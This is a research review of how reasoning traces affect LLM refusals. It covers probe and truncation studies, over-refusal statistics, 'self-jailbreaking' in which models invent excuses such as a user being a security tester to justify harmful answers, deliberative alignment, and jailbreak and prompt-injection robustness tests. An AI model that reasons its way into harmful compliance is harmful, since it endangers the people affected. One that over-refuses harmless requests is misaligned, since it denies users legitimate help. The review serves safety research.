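| Olmo 3 7B Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 |

All four models did badly at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Olmo 3 7B Think had a d′ of 1.98 in its developers' WildJailbreak test, but the harmless prompts in that test were much less likely to provoke a refusal. The values in this table should therefore be compared only with one another.

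The researchers first measured how early they could predict a refusal. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which it uses to choose what to write next. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, on this list at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse in its final answer. They scored the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

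The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the models. This means that, given one prompt the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe would rank them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the probe predicted whether the model would refuse a single prompt, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

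A similar probe that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The team also ran probes at 20 points within the prompt. The signal was weak until near the end, where it rose sharply, so the model seems to form a strong leaning as it finishes reading the request.

The trace may still affect the final answer. A probe trained on final answers could learn how thinking usually turns out for a certain kind of prompt, and so predict a change in the model's decision before it happens. To test whether the trace has an effect, researchers have to interfere with it.

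### Cutting the trace short

The Princeton team sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from every cut trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of

4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when they split seven to one and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. After only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in every model, so most sets of eight answers must have been unanimous. It fell further as the traces got longer.

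The researchers conclude that later thinking rarely changes the course a model sets early in its trace, which is a stronger claim than this measure alone can support. As they describe the test, the model has to answer as soon as its trace is cut off, so a low value means that answers from the same partial trace agree with each other. Those answers could still differ from the one the model would have given after finishing its trace. For example, a model that always refused after 20% of its thinking and always complied after 100% would score zero at both points. The first fifth of a long trace can also contain a fair amount of deliberation.

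In most of the models, cutting the reasoning trace later led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, but in GPT-OSS-20B it led to less compliance with both. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping point changed little.

### The same prompts with and without thinking

The most direct test compared answers with thinking on and off. For each prompt, the team sampled 32 answers in each mode and labelled the prompt "refused" if more than half were refusals. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same label when thinking was turned on.

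The remaining 3% to 30% can be a sizeable effect, since a change in 30% of labels would affect 750 of the 2,500 harmful prompts. But the changes mostly moved the two error rates in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse. When the team counted any shift in the right direction, however small, Phi-4-Reasoning looked somewhat better, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

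Only Qwen3-8B has an official setting for turning thinking off. The other three models had to answer after an empty reasoning trace, so some of the change measured in them could come from the unfamiliar format.

The Princeton test also requires more than better judgment, because a model must improve on both error rates to pass. Suppose thinking cut a model's attack success rate from 30% to 10% but raised its over-refusal rate from 10% to 12%. The model would fail the test even though its d′ would rise from 1.81 to 2.46, a large improvement. Comparing d′ between modes would show whether this had happened. Ettinger and colleagues found that d′ hardly changed for Qwen3-8B on other prompts, which supports the Princeton conclusion.

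### Changes of mind that change nothing

Reasoning traces often look like deliberation. A model may label a request dangerous, then identify a legitimate purpose, then return to the danger. The Princeton team tested whether these shifts affect the answer.

They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut the trace just before and just after each switch, sampled 100 answers from each shortened trace and compared the refusal rates.

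Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters of all switches happened when at least 95% of the answers were already going the same way. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so some real deliberation occurs, but the table shows that it is rare.

| Model | Switches per trace | Switches per trace that changed the refusal rate |
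|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

These figures probably understate the influence of the trace. With 100 answers on each side, the test would often miss a change of less than about 14 percentage points when the answers were evenly split. The sentence labels were also noisy. In a check, all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, so some apparent switches may have been labelling mistakes, which would have no effect on the answer. Reasoning in neutral sentences could also affect the answer, but the test would not count it as a switch.

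Kim and Kumar (2026) reached a similar view using a different test in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to Olmo 3 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and two small Qwen3 models, then scored the reasoning traces and answers with an automatic moderation tool. Most traces stayed largely harmless. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. Kim and Kumar describe this kind of reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

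Their evidence is weaker than the Princeton team's because a model can consider a request carefully without writing anything harmful. Their evidence also fits poorly with Li and colleagues' finding that models often gave a safe answer after an unsafe reasoning trace, though the two studies used different judges.

### Whether the prompts were too easy

An early decision can still be a good one. A person doesn't need to think for long before refusing to help with a murder, and a probe that predicted the refusal wouldn't show that their judgment was flawed. The Princeton researchers accept this. They cite research on mathematics and similar tasks in which probes could often predict a model's answer before it began reasoning, but much less reliably when the questions were hard.

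They reply that they chose difficult prompts. They left out AdvBench, StrongREJECT and other standard sets of harmful requests because the safer models refused nearly everything in them. The high error rates on the remaining prompts support the claim of difficulty.

However, a model can often get a prompt wrong without being uncertain about it. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts, and it may have confidently misjudged many of them as harmless, in which case its early leaning would be easy to detect. A better test would use only prompts on which the model's direct answers are split, say between 30% and 70% refusals, and check whether thinking shifts those answers in the right direction. The team's 32 samples per prompt are enough to identify these prompts.

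The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers respond that in Qwen3-32B and four other models, as in the main four, the hidden representations of refused and answered prompts are easy to separate at the start of the trace, harder in the middle and easy again at the end. They also cite evidence that larger models are not automatically safer. Neither reply shows that a much larger model would make as little use of its trace. The pattern in the extra models only concerns how easily the outcome can be read from the hidden representations.

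### How much the first token can change

A model's decision whether to refuse may be easy to change even if it is easy to predict. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1-distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They measured how strongly each model's hidden representations pointed towards refusal. On harmful prompts, this signal was fairly similar within each pair while the models read the request. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning model but stayed strong in the instruction-tuned one.

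The team then replaced that token. The distilled models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they eventually refused. Starting the trace with a single safety-related word instead cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B Llama distillation and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B Qwen distillation. So, at least in these models, an early leaning may predict the outcome well, but it does not determine it.

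But changing the opening did not clearly improve the models' judgment of what to refuse. Yang and colleagues also measured over-refusal on XSTest, using a longer opening phrase about safety.

| Distilled model | Attack success rate on StrongREJECT | Over-refusal rate on XSTest | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 37.3% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 22.4% | 1.95 → 2.01 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.2% → 24.6% | 13.2% → 38.0% | 1.14 → 0.99 |

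The d′ values are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different test sets and the calculation counts every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal. Even so, the opening phrase made both models much more cautious and left their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about the same. The Princeton team saw similar trade-offs when they tested existing defences.

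### Larger and commercial models

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) extends the comparison to larger models, including several available only through a hosted service. Each model received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless but sensitive ones from OR-Bench in each of three runs. The score is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that refused both kinds equally often would score 0.

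| Reasoning model | Direct-answer model | Reasoning score | Direct-answer score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.36 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

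Only R1 was clearly better than its direct-answer counterpart. The QwQ difference could easily be due to chance, and the Gemini difference is borderline. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests and 49% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% and about 7%. The d′ for o4-mini was about 1.8, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

These results compare separately trained models, so they cannot isolate the effect of thinking. The study treats the two Qwen3-235B versions as one model with thinking turned on or off, but their names match the versions that Alibaba trained separately in July 2025. The results still suggest that the Princeton finding may not be limited to small models.

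The same study sorted 2,844 traces by how the model reasoned. When the model treated the decision as difficult and argued both sides, it decided correctly on 81% of harmful requests and 81% of harmless ones. When it assessed the request briefly and treated the decision as obvious, it decided correctly on 61% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones. The study presents the brief assessments as a warning sign because their mistakes are concentrated on harmful requests.

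The brief assessments, however, had a slightly higher d′ (2.16) than the traces that argued both sides (1.76). The two groups again differ mainly in how readily the model refuses. Models may also argue both sides mainly when a request is difficult, which would lower d′ for those traces even if the arguing helped.

### Judging other people's text

Companies also use language models as filters that label a user's prompt or another model's reply as safe or unsafe. Labeling is a cleaner test of judgment because the model only has to classify the text, not help its author.

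In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this task with and without thinking. Some were ordinary chat models prompted to reason, some were reasoning models with their traces suppressed, and one was a Llama model the researchers had trained as a safety filter. They calculated a score between 0 and 1 from the probability each model gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe".

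A filter normally flags text that scores above 0.5, but its operator often needs to raise that threshold to reduce false alarms. At the standard threshold, the trained Llama filter wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text with thinking on, which would be unacceptable in a service where nearly all requests are harmless. Chegini and colleagues therefore also measured how much unsafe text each model caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 1% of safe text. The table gives results for five of the nine models, with thinking off and then on.

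| Model | Accuracy at the standard threshold | Unsafe text caught with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained as a filter | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| R1 distillation of Qwen 32B | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Thinking raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, usually by only a few points, but it lowered the catch rate measured under the 1% limit in all nine.

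A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A filter scores 1,000 safe texts and 1,000 unsafe ones, first without thinking and then with it.

| Score | Safe texts, thinking off | Unsafe texts, thinking off | Safe texts, thinking on | Unsafe texts, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 500 | 50 | 860 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 90 | 300 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 | 900 | 200 | 940 | 120 |

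At the standard threshold of 0.5, the filter correctly classifies 1,700 of the 2,000 texts (85%) with thinking off and 1,820 (91%) with thinking on. If the operator can accept only 10 false alarms, a threshold of 0.9 with thinking off meets that limit and still catches 500 unsafe texts (50%).

With thinking on, 50 safe texts score above 0.9, so the threshold has to be higher still. If safe and unsafe texts are evenly mixed above 0.9, a threshold that excludes four fifths of the safe ones also excludes four fifths of the unsafe ones. The filter would then catch only 172 unsafe texts, or 17%. It makes fewer mistakes with thinking on, but makes them with such high confidence that the operator cannot separate them from its correct decisions.

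With thinking on, most of the trained filter's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that were wrong. With thinking off, more of them were between 0.3 and 0.7. In one case, a user asked for a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave the request a 9% probability of being unsafe. The probability rose to 99% as the model generated speculation in its trace about vulnerable viewers and get-rich-quick schemes.

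Chegini and colleagues also averaged these probabilities over many false alarms and found that they rose steadily during the trace. But this average includes only texts that the model ended up flagging, so the final probabilities had to be high. The spread of scores across all texts is therefore better evidence that reasoning makes the model overconfident.

In a test with Llama 3 8B, asking the model to list reasons for and against barely helped, raising the catch rate from 16% to about 21%, compared with 44% with no reasoning. Averaging the thinking and non-thinking scores worked better. For the five chat models in the study, the average caught about as much unsafe text under the 1% limit as the non-thinking score alone, and was usually more accurate.

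The accuracy gains do not necessarily show better judgment either. Seven of the nine models had slightly lower AUROC on safety text with thinking on, meaning they ranked unsafe text above safe text less reliably. In one comparison, thinking mainly made Llama 3 8B more lenient. With thinking off, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Chegini and colleagues report that thinking corrected 705 of these mistakes and introduced only 63 new false alarms, but the model's overall accuracy on safety text fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must also have missed more unsafe text.

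### When there is something to check

The Apple results don't fully fit the Princeton claim that the outcome is largely settled at the start, because thinking reversed hundreds of Llama 3 8B's verdicts when it classified text. But both studies found that a trace can contain a lot of argument without making the model better at separating harmful from harmless. In the Princeton study, the models' arguments mostly didn't change the decision they were already likely to make. The Apple filters often became nearly certain after reasoning, whether or not they were right.

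Thinking helped more in Apple's other task, deciding whether a document supported an answer. It raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 81.4% to 85.8% and improved its AUROC. On questions about COVID-19 research, it raised the share of unsupported answers caught under the 1% limit from 27% to 71%, but that share fell on several of the other sets of documents.

This fits the earlier results in which thinking clearly improved judgment. In one, Qwen3-8B checked whether a patient's record named the user, and in the other, Qwen3.8 agents checked bookings against a guest's medical advice. In both cases, the model had the information it needed to make the right decision, and the trace let it combine that information.

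A disguised harmful request usually contains nothing that would let the model check it. If a user claims to be a safety researcher, the model has no record to check the claim against, and more reasoning may only produce more reasons to accept or doubt it. A written safety policy might give the model something to check the request against. GPT-OSS-20B, which often refers to OpenAI's policy in its traces, changed its stance less often than the other three models in the Princeton study. But a larger share of its changes affected the answer (about 29%, compared with 8% to 21%). Thinking still made it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

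## Why do some models reason their way into harmful answers?

Some reasoning models invent the kind of cover story that people often give when they want help with something harmful. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, give the example of a user who asks for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model's reasoning trace contains a statement that this is a serious crime, followed by a suggestion that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request doesn't mention security work. The model then outlines the theft.

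Yong and Bach use the term *self-jailbreaking* for cases where a model recognises that a request is harmful, then reasons its way into helping without the user deceiving it. In other traces, the model assumes the request is hypothetical, educational or for a story, that answering could do some good, or that the user lives in a country with different laws.

### Which models did it, and how often

The nine models in the study had learned to reason from material that had little or nothing to do with safety.

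| Model | Starting model | Parameters | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three sizes) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7, 14 and 32 billion | Fine-tuning on 1,000 science and puzzle examples |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Qwen | 7 billion | Fine-tuning on R1's traces |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Fine-tuning on R1's traces |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
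| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Code |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | R1 distillation of Qwen | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| UniReason-Qwen3-RL | Qwen3 | 14 billion | Reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples |

Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT and scored only the final answers. The ordinary comparison models complied less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models complied 60% to 95% of the time. Self-jailbreaking was involved in 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, depending on the model. In the rest, the judge, GPT-5, did not identify an excuse for complying.

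The scoring somewhat exaggerates the high rates. The judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including vague general guidance. *First Token Matters* measured an attack success rate of 37% for the 8B Llama distillation on the same test set, compared with at least 60% here. But the ordinary models' rates were below 5% under the same rule, so the increase is real.

The s1.1 models are the most informative because they started as finished chat models and their training data is public. Yong and Bach did not come across common excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "fiction", in that data, so the models seem to have applied a general habit of reasoning to harmful requests rather than copied the excuses from it.

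### Whether the models knew the requests were harmful

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. This figure partly results from the method, because the judge's instructions define self-jailbreaking as making excuses for a request that the model clearly understands is harmful.

Yong and Bach also asked three of the models whether each request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Every request was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The result shows that the models could still label these requests correctly, but not that the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

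### How an excuse changes the model's internal state

To find out what happens during the trace, Yong and Bach examined the model's internal state (its hidden representations). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for s1.1-7B, opposite instructions, such as treating every request as harmful or treating every request as safe. The average difference between its internal states under the two instructions gave them a *direction* for perceived harm. They found a direction for compliance in the same way. They could then measure how far each sentence in s1.1-7B's trace moved the model along each direction.

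In 102 hand-checked cases, excuses raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The units are arbitrary, so these changes need to be compared with the effect of a different sentence in the same place. When Yong and Bach had the model rewrite each sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, the compliance score changed by −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by +0.1. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse itself must have caused the shift.

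That shift may still not be why the model complied. A sentence about a student doing research would probably score as less harmful on this kind of measurement whether or not the sentence influenced the answer.

In a more direct test, the researchers waited until s1.1-7B had written an excuse, then pushed its internal state back towards perceived harm while it wrote the rest. Without this change, about 90% of its answers scored 3 out of 5, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. The harder they pushed, the more often the model refused. In one case, it had been about to give instructions for building a website that promotes hate crimes, but refused instead.

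A stronger sense of harm can still stop the model late in its reasoning trace. The test does not prove that losing this sense caused the harmful answer, because a strong enough intervention might make the model refuse any request. Applying the same intervention to harmless requests would have helped rule that out.

### Excuses, warnings and faulty logic

Mao and colleagues divided each reasoning trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they examined, the model noticed the risk and then overrode its own judgment. In the rest, it never recognised the harm. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of unsafe answers in which the model overrode its own judgment was 93.7%.

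They sorted the overrides into three categories. In *benign reframing*, the model decides that the user has an innocent purpose. In *warning*, it decides that a disclaimer makes it acceptable to answer. In *logical fallacies*, it is confused by complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and draws the wrong conclusion.

| Model | Benign reframing | Warning | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
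| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| R1 distillation of Llama 70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

Warnings are the largest category for every model, which limits how much Yong and Bach's explanation can cover. A model that reframes a request has come to assess it as less harmful, whereas one that adds a warning may still assess it as harmful but wrongly treat a disclaimer as enough.

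The different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' estimates. If warnings are left out, the other two categories account for about 40% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers (43% of 93.7%), which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%.

The prompts also differ. Mao and colleagues used disguised requests from WildJailbreak, so in some cases of benign reframing, the model will simply be accepting the user's cover story. StrongREJECT's requests are undisguised, so it gives better evidence that models generate justifications for complying when the prompt doesn't supply one.

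### What mathematics training does to the weights

Yong and Bach compared models that had reasoning training and wrote a trace with models that had neither. Their large increase in harmful answers therefore combines a training effect with an inference-time effect. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, provide some evidence on each. (An earlier version of the paper was called *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*.)

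The researchers fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,400 school math problems with worked solutions, then tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. As a control, they also fine-tuned the models on the same stories with the math removed. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The original question is how many she sold altogether, while the control question is what she sold, so the model only has to copy the word "clips".

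The table shows the change in the share of harmful responses, in percentage points.

| Model | After mathematics | After copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | +5.06 |
| OLMoE 7x1B | −0.42 | −4.39 | +3.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | +10.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | +3.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | +6.30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | +5.32 |
| Mistral 7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | +4.12 |
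| Mixtral 8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | +3.33 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +5.32 |

With only 300 requests, a 5-point difference in one model could easily be chance. But every model was less safe after training on mathematics than after training on copying, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The averages don't show that in the two Mistral models, most of the increase also appeared after copying, so almost any fine-tuning seems to weaken their safety training. Copying is also an imperfect control, because a worked solution is longer than a copied phrase and gives the model more text to learn from.

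Six of the eight models have no thinking mode, so a separate reasoning trace can't explain their results. In Qwen3-4B, which does have one, mathematics training caused a 44% drop in an internal signal that separates refusals from compliance, even with thinking turned off. These results suggest that reasoning training can make a model less inclined to refuse, even before it writes any trace.

One possible reason is that mathematics and safety rely on some of the same neurons. When Yan and colleagues switched off the neurons most strongly linked to refusing, harmful responses rose by an average of 13 points and mathematics accuracy fell by 18. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered harmful responses by 2 points and accuracy by 7. Training that adjusts the refusal-linked neurons for mathematics could therefore also disrupt refusals.

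The style of reasoning in the training data mattered more than the mathematics. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini edit longer solutions in two ways while keeping the answers correct. One version took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or relying on familiar patterns. The other removed these habits. Averaged over the eight models, harmful responses rose by 14.9 points after training on the first version and 1.8 points after training on the second. Mixtral accounts for all of the 1.8-point increase, and five of the models became safer after training on the second version. So a developer may be able to teach mathematics with little loss of safety by choosing the worked solutions carefully.

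### What the trace adds

Yan and colleagues also measured the inference-time effect, by switching thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models without any further training.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The effect is in the same direction as in Mao and colleagues' switching test on WildJailbreak. But most of HEx-PHI's requests are plain, so disguised prompts can't be the only reason thinking makes Qwen3 less safe.

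Both effects therefore seem real, but their relative size is uncertain. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which forcing reasoning models to skip their traces made them much safer, and argue that it did so by removing the opportunity for self-jailbreaking. Li and colleagues, however, found that distilled models had become less safe whether or not they wrote a trace.

Yong and Bach's measurements show that training affects compliance before the reasoning trace begins. At the last token of a harmful request, s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than the Qwen model it came from.

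### A repair with 50 safety examples

Yong and Bach undid most of the damage by adding 50 safety examples to s1.1's 1,000 science and puzzle examples and retraining the 7B model from the original Qwen model. The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 traces that reason over written safety policies. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, so the retrained model refused or gave no useful help with more than 95% of the requests. Its scores on mathematics and science tests did not fall.

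A similar repair of a Llama model reduced its rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the repaired models still complied 19.7% and 24.6% of the time. Using all of STAR-1 lowered the Llama figure only to 21.4%, so the 50 examples probably fell short because of their kind rather than their number. STAR-1's harmful requests are plain, and a model may need disguised examples to learn to refuse disguised requests.

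The main gap in this evidence is that Yong and Bach did not test whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* suggests they might. When the Princeton researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the full STAR-1 set, its attack success rate fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Its d′ fell from 0.43 to 0.34, so the model became much more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Over-refusal also rose in two of the other three models. Fifty examples mixed into other training may increase over-refusal less than 1,000 on their own, but attack success rates alone can't show whether they do.

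About 37% of the repaired s1.1 model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning trace, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score before thinking had fallen, which suggests the training worked mainly by making the model less ready to comply.

Mao and colleagues tried to correct the faulty reasoning. They had each model rewrite the part of its trace where it overrode its own judgment, then trained the model on about 14,000 corrected examples. This reduced Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%, while its score on a mathematics competition stayed at about 82%. Training on STAR-1 only reduced the attack success rate to 16.8%, and it lowered the mathematics score to 73%. But the corrected examples all came from harmful requests, and the safety tests included no harmless ones, so over-refusal is a concern here too.

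### If the decision is readable before thinking starts

The Princeton researchers could usually predict from the first token of a trace whether a model would refuse. Excuses in the trace may still cause harmful answers, because a predictable outcome can depend on the steps that lead to it.

Two hypothetical models each make an excuse in 90% of their traces and comply 87.5% of the time overall. The first complies 95% of the time after an excuse and 20% of the time without one, while the second complies at the same rate either way. Someone who predicted compliance before the trace began would be right equally often for both models. But preventing the excuses would cut the first model's compliance to 20% and leave the second's unchanged.

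Most of Yong and Bach's models were trained to reason with little or no safety material, while at least some of the Princeton models had safety examples in their reasoning training. A model that hasn't been trained to reason about harmful requests may be more likely to answer them after generating a justification for doing so.

There is evidence for both views. The repaired s1.1 model often refused even after making an excuse, so an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. In the Princeton study, changes of direction in the trace also affected the answer only rarely. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in one 8B distilled model depended on both its internal state and its trace.

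The most likely explanation is that training makes a model more or less inclined to comply, and that this inclination affects both whether its reasoning produces a justification for complying and whether that justification leads to a harmful answer. The reasoning trace would then matter most for requests that the model might either answer or refuse.

### An experiment that could settle it

Each study did part of the experiment needed. Yong and Bach replaced excuses with other sentences, but then compared the model's internal state, not its final answers. The Princeton researchers compared final answers, but they cut the trace and made the model answer without further reasoning.

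A better test would let s1.1-7B reason until it wrote its first excuse. Half of the runs would keep the excuse. In the other half, the model would replace it, generating new sentences until one neither excused nor refused the request. Every run would then continue to a final answer. Because the two groups would share the same weights and earlier text, a difference in their refusal rates would show the effect of the excuse.

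The replacement sentences should come from the model itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a trace had smaller and less stable effects than text the model had generated. A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, so researchers would have to keep replacing excuses throughout the trace.

They should also record how strongly the model was inclined to comply before the trace began. If removing the excuses greatly reduced compliance even when that inclination was strong, the trace would be an important cause of the harmful answers. If compliance hardly changed, the excuses would mostly justify a decision the model had already made. Repeating the test on the version with 50 safety examples would show whether the repair made the model less inclined to comply from the start, less affected by its own excuses, or both.

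## What follows for safety methods that rely on deliberation?

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think about written safety rules before they answer. Turning off this thinking makes a similarly trained model less safe, which is some evidence that the thinking matters. But when the Princeton team tested nine ways of adding safety reasoning to open models, the methods that were best at preventing harmful answers usually also made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

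### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method in December 2024 and said that the company had used it on o1 and its related models. Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which example answers were good. The model learned from the examples without seeing the rules, so it had to infer them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in five steps:

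1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts sorted by type of risk, and puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt. The model writes a trace that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the rules scores these responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, traces and answers. The traces still refer to the rules, so the model learns to recall them without a reminder.
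5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and a judge with access to the rules rewards responses that follow them.

No human has to write or label the example responses. In OpenAI's sample trace, a user disguises a request for payment methods that the police can't track. The model works out what the user is asking, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

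OpenAI also tested how much each stage contributes. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese article *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refines its safety reasoning.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, but published these results only as a chart. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) gives figures for similar tests. The table converts them to error rates, so lower is better.

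| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe responses to requests with images | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests with images | 52% | 4% |

These results suggest much better judgment. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ rises from about 2.0 to 3.0 on the text tests and from 2.3 to 3.5 on the image tests. The XSTest difference is about four prompts out of 250, so it could be chance, but the drop in unsafe text responses is large.

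However, GPT-4o and o1 differ in much of their training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about the rules. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also noted that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without deliberative alignment. Attackers would presumably adapt. He also worried that the method, which helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes within a set of rules, could help a model with bad goals pursue them more effectively.

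### Does thinking longer protect a model?

A month later, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they think for longer. They changed only how much the models reasoned, without training them against these attacks.

Longer thinking helped most when the right response was clear. In some tests, the models had to solve a math problem while an attacker tried to make them answer 42 or add 1 to the correct result. In others, they had to answer a question using a web page that contained malicious instructions. With enough thinking, the attack success rate fell close to zero in most of these tests. Longer thinking also made the models safer on 60 harmful requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks.

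Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level and tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

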